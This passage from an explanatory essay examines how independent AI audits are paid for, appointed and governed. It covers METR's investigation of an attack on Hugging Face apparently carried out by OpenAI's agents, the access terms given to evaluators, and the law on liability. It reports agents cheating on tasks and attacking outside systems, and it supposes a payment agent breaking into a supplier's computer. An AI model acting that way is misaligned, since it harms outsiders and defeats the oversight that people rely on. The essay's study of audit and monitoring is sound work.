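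| A public authority appoints the auditor | The authority, through its legal powers | The authority, within secrecy laws | The authority |

A developer that audits itself has the best access, but it may still fail to notice a problem. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI investigated its own agents and engaged outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate key findings. At least a week had passed between the first problematic behaviour and OpenAI's discovery that its own models were behind the attack, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Outsiders reading a self-audit also can't tell whether the developer found nothing or left something out.

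Companies today pay for most outside audits of their own algorithms, as Ghanem and Al-Bander point out. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, accepts such payment as long as it doesn't depend on the findings. It also says that AI developers should not own or govern their evaluators, or do other significant business with them. Even under these conditions, an evaluator has a reason to please the developer, because it wants its contract renewed.

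Who chooses the auditor can matter as much as who pays it. Suppose three audit firms each have an independent 30% chance of approving a doubtful model. The developer gets approval 30% of the time if a regulator picks one firm, but about 66% of the time (1 − 0.7³) if it can try all three in private and publish only the best result.

METR is the main example of an outside body that takes no fees from the companies it assesses. It raised commitments of around $71 million in six months of 2026, so it doesn't need their money. But like anyone outside a company, it needs that company's permission to study an unreleased model.

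Bank supervision is the usual model for public appointment. Regulators station examiners inside the largest banks, and Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic compares its scheme for outside evaluators to this practice. The comparison fits the evaluators' daily work better than their legal position, because Anthropic could end its scheme, while a bank can't dismiss its examiners.

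In Ghanem and Al-Bander's calculations, who appoints the auditor matters less than what technology and records the auditor uses. Replacing a paid outside firm with a regulator's appointee, and changing nothing else, raises the worst-case detection rate from 77.3% to 85.9%. The rate is 8.9% for an outside firm that uses the audited company's model family, and 51.6% for an internal team with different technology and well-protected records.

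Those figures rest on assumed values, and they probably understate how much it matters who appoints the auditor. The model assumes that whoever controls an auditor affects only how often it reports the faults it finds, which is 60% of the time for an internal team, 90% for a paid firm and always for a regulator's appointee. In practice, a developer that controls access can also limit which faults the auditor can find.

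### The terms of METR's visit to OpenAI

OpenAI set some of the terms of the investigation into the Hugging Face attack. It first offered the investigators two days at its offices, and it chose the period they could examine, 26 June to 13 July. The investigation covered seven agreed questions and excluded earlier incidents during training, the later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, OpenAI's handling of the affair and its plans to prevent another one. The investigators also could not run the internal model that was mainly responsible, which OpenAI had blocked even its own researchers from using.

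OpenAI agreed at the start that Wijk and colleagues could publish the general scope and terms of their investigation, but it could redact any other non-public information. The investigators' private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 of these in the public report, and the investigators paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also commented on structure, emphasis and tone, and the investigators made some changes in response. They state at the top of the public report that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing else important to their conclusions.

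An investigation on these terms can be criticised as not independent, because the company under investigation set the questions, could edit the answers and would decide whether to invite the investigators again. In METR's account, Wijk and colleagues concede part of this. They write that they knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this affected their judgement during drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their conclusions and call the exercise an excellent precedent.

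Their defence is partly convincing. OpenAI invited them back twice after they complained of gaps in the data, and the report contains plenty that embarrasses OpenAI. The choice of questions probably suffered most. Readers can learn in detail how the agents cheated, but they have no outside assessment of whether OpenAI responded well.

These terms were already better than METR's usual ones. Two months earlier, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published about GPT-5.6 Sol. An exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March had given METR more freedom. None of the companies had the right to approve the public text of METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), but each could redact its own non-public information. Until a company approved any of that information for publication, it could also withdraw without anyone disclosing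 it, so readers can't rule out that a fifth company took part and withdrew. METR adds that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant.

### Asking for an employee's access

In late July 2026, METR published an outline of what questions an outside investigation of misbehaving agents should answer, what access it might need and how it should share its findings. In October it proposed alignment assessments, which would survey a developer's agents broadly for misaligned behaviour and try to establish the worst those agents could plausibly do. METR had also asked to examine internal incidents.

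Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes the proposal's main request. Ideally, evaluators could use a developer's code and infrastructure, including its training code and simulators, as freely as staff researching the same questions. They could then run their own experiments. If an agent cheats on an impossible task, for example, they could change the task or the training to see whether the cheating stops, which transcripts alone can rarely establish.

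Anthropic came close to meeting the request. It announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had started to give a METR team access like an employee's. According to Infobae, the six team members have company laptops, office space and the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Employees may share information with them as they would with a colleague, except for customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in a few predefined categories. METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified.

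Only METR has these terms. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that evaluates narrower risks for Anthropic, needs the company's approval before it publishes. Evaluators described as independent can therefore work under very different terms, even for the same company.

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised employee-like access. The agreements OpenAI signed in November with METR and three other organisations offer less. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run and may set its own priorities within that run. OpenAI acknowledges that this is narrower than METR's proposal.

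A six-person team from Apollo Research will spend four months at OpenAI, which chooses which staff Apollo may talk to. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish something an employee said only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say so. Transluce, a research lab that will check OpenAI's alignment tests, can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

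Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, objects that in many cases OpenAI also approves each member of the research teams. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements as a first step but points out that none of them covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. That gap seems more serious, because evaluators can't judge the company's conduct from access to a model, however good.

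An auditor also depends on employees who are willing to talk, so a guarantee that the developer won't dismiss the auditor does less good if the developer can dismiss those employees. In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who, according to thezvi, had been closely involved in the Hugging Face investigation. OpenAI said that they had broken its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Whoever is right, other employees may now be more careful.

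### What the law requires

As of December 2026, the law requires little of this. The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically (Article 12) and to have human oversight (Article 14). It also requires companies that use these systems to monitor them (Article 26). But the EU postponed these obligations in 2026. According to Ghanem and Al-Bander, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to the products covered by Annex I. An agent that pays suppliers is probably not high-risk, so the invoice company may never have these duties.

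Article 43 requires either the company that makes a high-risk system or an authorised outside organisation, called a notified body, to check that the system complies. Which of them does so depends on the system. The article does not address what technology the checker shares with the system or who could have altered the evidence.

Illinois has gone further on outside audits. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes SB 315, which the state's governor signed in July. From 1 January 2028, developers that build the most advanced models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to commission independent compliance audits and publish summaries. The word "commission" suggests that the developer will choose and pay the auditor. If so, the law would not stop a developer from replacing a strict auditor with a more lenient one.

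The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary and encourages companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". Anthropic and OpenAI have presented their new agreements as part of that commitment. CNBC reports that it is still undecided who should fund the evaluators, how much access they should get and whom they should report to.

These rules seem to have been written for human auditors. The EU's requirement for human oversight suggests that an oversight agent may assist a person but not replace one. A firm that did all its reading with AI could still meet the accord's description of an external auditor. New York City has required independent bias audits of automated hiring tools since 2023, and its definition of independence covers only who controls the auditor. A UK government toolkit for AI in public bodies asks for testers who are independent of the project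 team, but those testers could use the same model as the system they test.

Financial audit regulators come closer to addressing AI auditors. In the US, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board stresses that people must keep supervising the output of generative AI in audits. But this applies to AI that helps audit a company's accounts, not to AI that audits other AI.

The closest thing to an outside audit of oversight agents is voluntary for now. In 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks testing Anthropic's internal monitoring of its agents. Another METR employee and one from Redwood Research later did the same at OpenAI. METR says both exercises found new vulnerabilities. The invoice company could ask for a similar test before it lets its auditor hold real payments.

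### Who pays when the auditor is wrong?

Neither the payment agent nor its auditor can own money or appear in court, so any loss has to fall on a person or a company. Who bears it varies by country and contract, and courts have had few chances to consider oversight agents, but ordinary commercial relationships are a reasonable starting point.

If the auditor wrongly holds a payment, the supplier's claim is against the company that ordered the goods, received them and paid late. The company probably can't excuse the delay by blaming its own software, because the supplier had no say in choosing it. If the auditor misses a fraudulent invoice, the company bears the loss unless it can recover the money from the fraudster or the bank.

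Responsibility for harm to an outsider is harder to assign. Suppose the payment agent breaks into a supplier's computer to get a missing receipt, and the monitor fails to stop it. The supplier would probably make its claim against the company that ran the agent. The monitor's failure would matter mainly as evidence of whether the company had taken reasonable care. A company that ignored months of warnings from its monitor might be in a worse position than one without a monitor.

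The company may be able to recover some of its loss from the firm that sold it the auditor, but sales contracts often cap what the seller has to pay. If the cap is one year's fee of $20,000 and a fraud the auditor missed costs $300,000, the company still loses $280,000.

The contract can also change how the auditor behaves. Suppose a wrong hold costs *C*, a missed bad payment costs *H*, and the seller pays a share *t* of the first loss and *s* of the second. A seller that wants to minimise its own payments will set the auditor to hold a payment whenever the chance *p* that it is bad satisfies:

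*p* > *tC* / (*tC* + *sH*)

If a wrong hold costs $200 and a bad payment costs $1,000, the company does best to hold payments with more than a one in six chance of being fraudulent. A seller that pays the same share of both losses would choose the same threshold. If it pays half the cost of missed frauds but only a tenth of the cost of wrong holds, its threshold falls to about 4%, and many more honest suppliers will wait for their money. If it pays nothing for wrong holds, its cheapest option is to hold everything. A company that negotiates hard over missed fraud but forgets about wrong holds may therefore unintentionally end up with an auditor that is too strict.

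### Why a named person signs

Under Ghanem and Al-Bander's rule, a named human signs the audit opinion and may withhold it. They say this matches what UK and US audit regulators expect. An outsider can check who signed and whether that person could really have refused.

One practical reason to name a person who signs the audit opinion is that she can explain it under questioning, and can lose her job or professional licence for signing something she knew to be false. An AI auditor has no comparable stake in the result. Without a signature, the company can blame the seller, the seller can blame the model's developer, and a supplier with a complaint may find nobody who accepts responsibility.

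A signature can also add independence, but only if the signer repeats some of the important checks herself. If she only reads the auditor's summary before signing, she becomes accountable for the audit without having independently checked any of it.

Nobody could repeat every check on 100,000 payments, but the signer can reasonably vouch for how the audit was done: which records the AI auditor read, how often it had been wrong on planted cases, and what she found when she checked a sample herself. Financial auditors have signed opinions for generations, yet a review by the UK's Financial Reporting Council, cited by Ghanem and Al-Bander, found that none of the six largest audit firms formally monitored how its automated tools affected the quality of audits.

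A monitor that decides in seconds can't wait for someone to sign off on each decision, so the people named as answerable for it should be those who approved its powers and the threshold at which it blocks. At the invoice company, that would be the finance director and the head of internal audit. If a signer's employer can dismiss her for withholding an opinion, she has little real authority to withhold one, so it matters who appoints the signer as well as who appoints the auditor.

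### Should outside audits be compulsory?

Compulsory audits would remove some of the weaknesses in METR's arrangements. A developer couldn't withdraw quietly, and an evaluator wouldn't have to soften a report for fear of not being invited back. The objections to compulsory audits concern secrets, money and people.

An auditor with an employee's access could leak training methods or details that help attackers, who may find a small nonprofit easier to break into than a large developer. METR disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in 2026 and later probed its systems, although it believes they reached nothing sensitive. Having auditors work on the developer's premises and equipment, as Anthropic does, reduces this risk. Confidentiality can also protect the auditor's tests. MINT Research describes a pilot in which, according to Google DeepMind staff, Google can't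 see the evaluator's test prompts, which should make it harder to prepare a model for a particular test.

Cost is a weaker objection for the largest developers. The model time for the Hugging Face investigation cost about $400,000, which is 0.08% of the Illinois law's $500 million revenue threshold. Staff would add to that, but the total would still be small for a company of that size. For the invoice company, the same bill could exceed what its payment agent saves, so a revenue threshold makes sense.

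Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that the problem is who pays the evaluators. A public authority could hire auditors with money from a levy on developers, so that developers would fund the audits without choosing the auditors. The authority might be slow or yield to political pressure, but developers could no longer shop for a favourable opinion.

The shortage of auditors is the strongest argument against moving quickly. CNBC describes a handful of small groups, mostly nonprofits. The AI Evaluator Forum wants each developer to admit several organisations with different expertise. If five developers each hosted three teams of six, they would need 90 qualified people at once. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate. This rule is sensible, but it probably excludes many of the former employees who know the company's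 systems best. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some evaluators also face political attacks for their close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a long-standing interest in AI risk.

A law that required every developer to be audited next year would probably produce many weak audits. Auditors without enough time or expertise tend to work from a checklist, and the study of Chilean purchasing shows how a checklist can distort the work it is meant to check. Illinois's delay until 2028 leaves time to train auditors, and starting with the few largest developers keeps the number of audits manageable.

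Audit firms will also be tempted to fill the gap with AI. The Hugging Face investigators had to do this, even though their analysis agents often misjudged what they read. A law on outside audits could at least require each firm to disclose which model read the evidence, how often that model was wrong in tests, and how much of the evidence a person checked.
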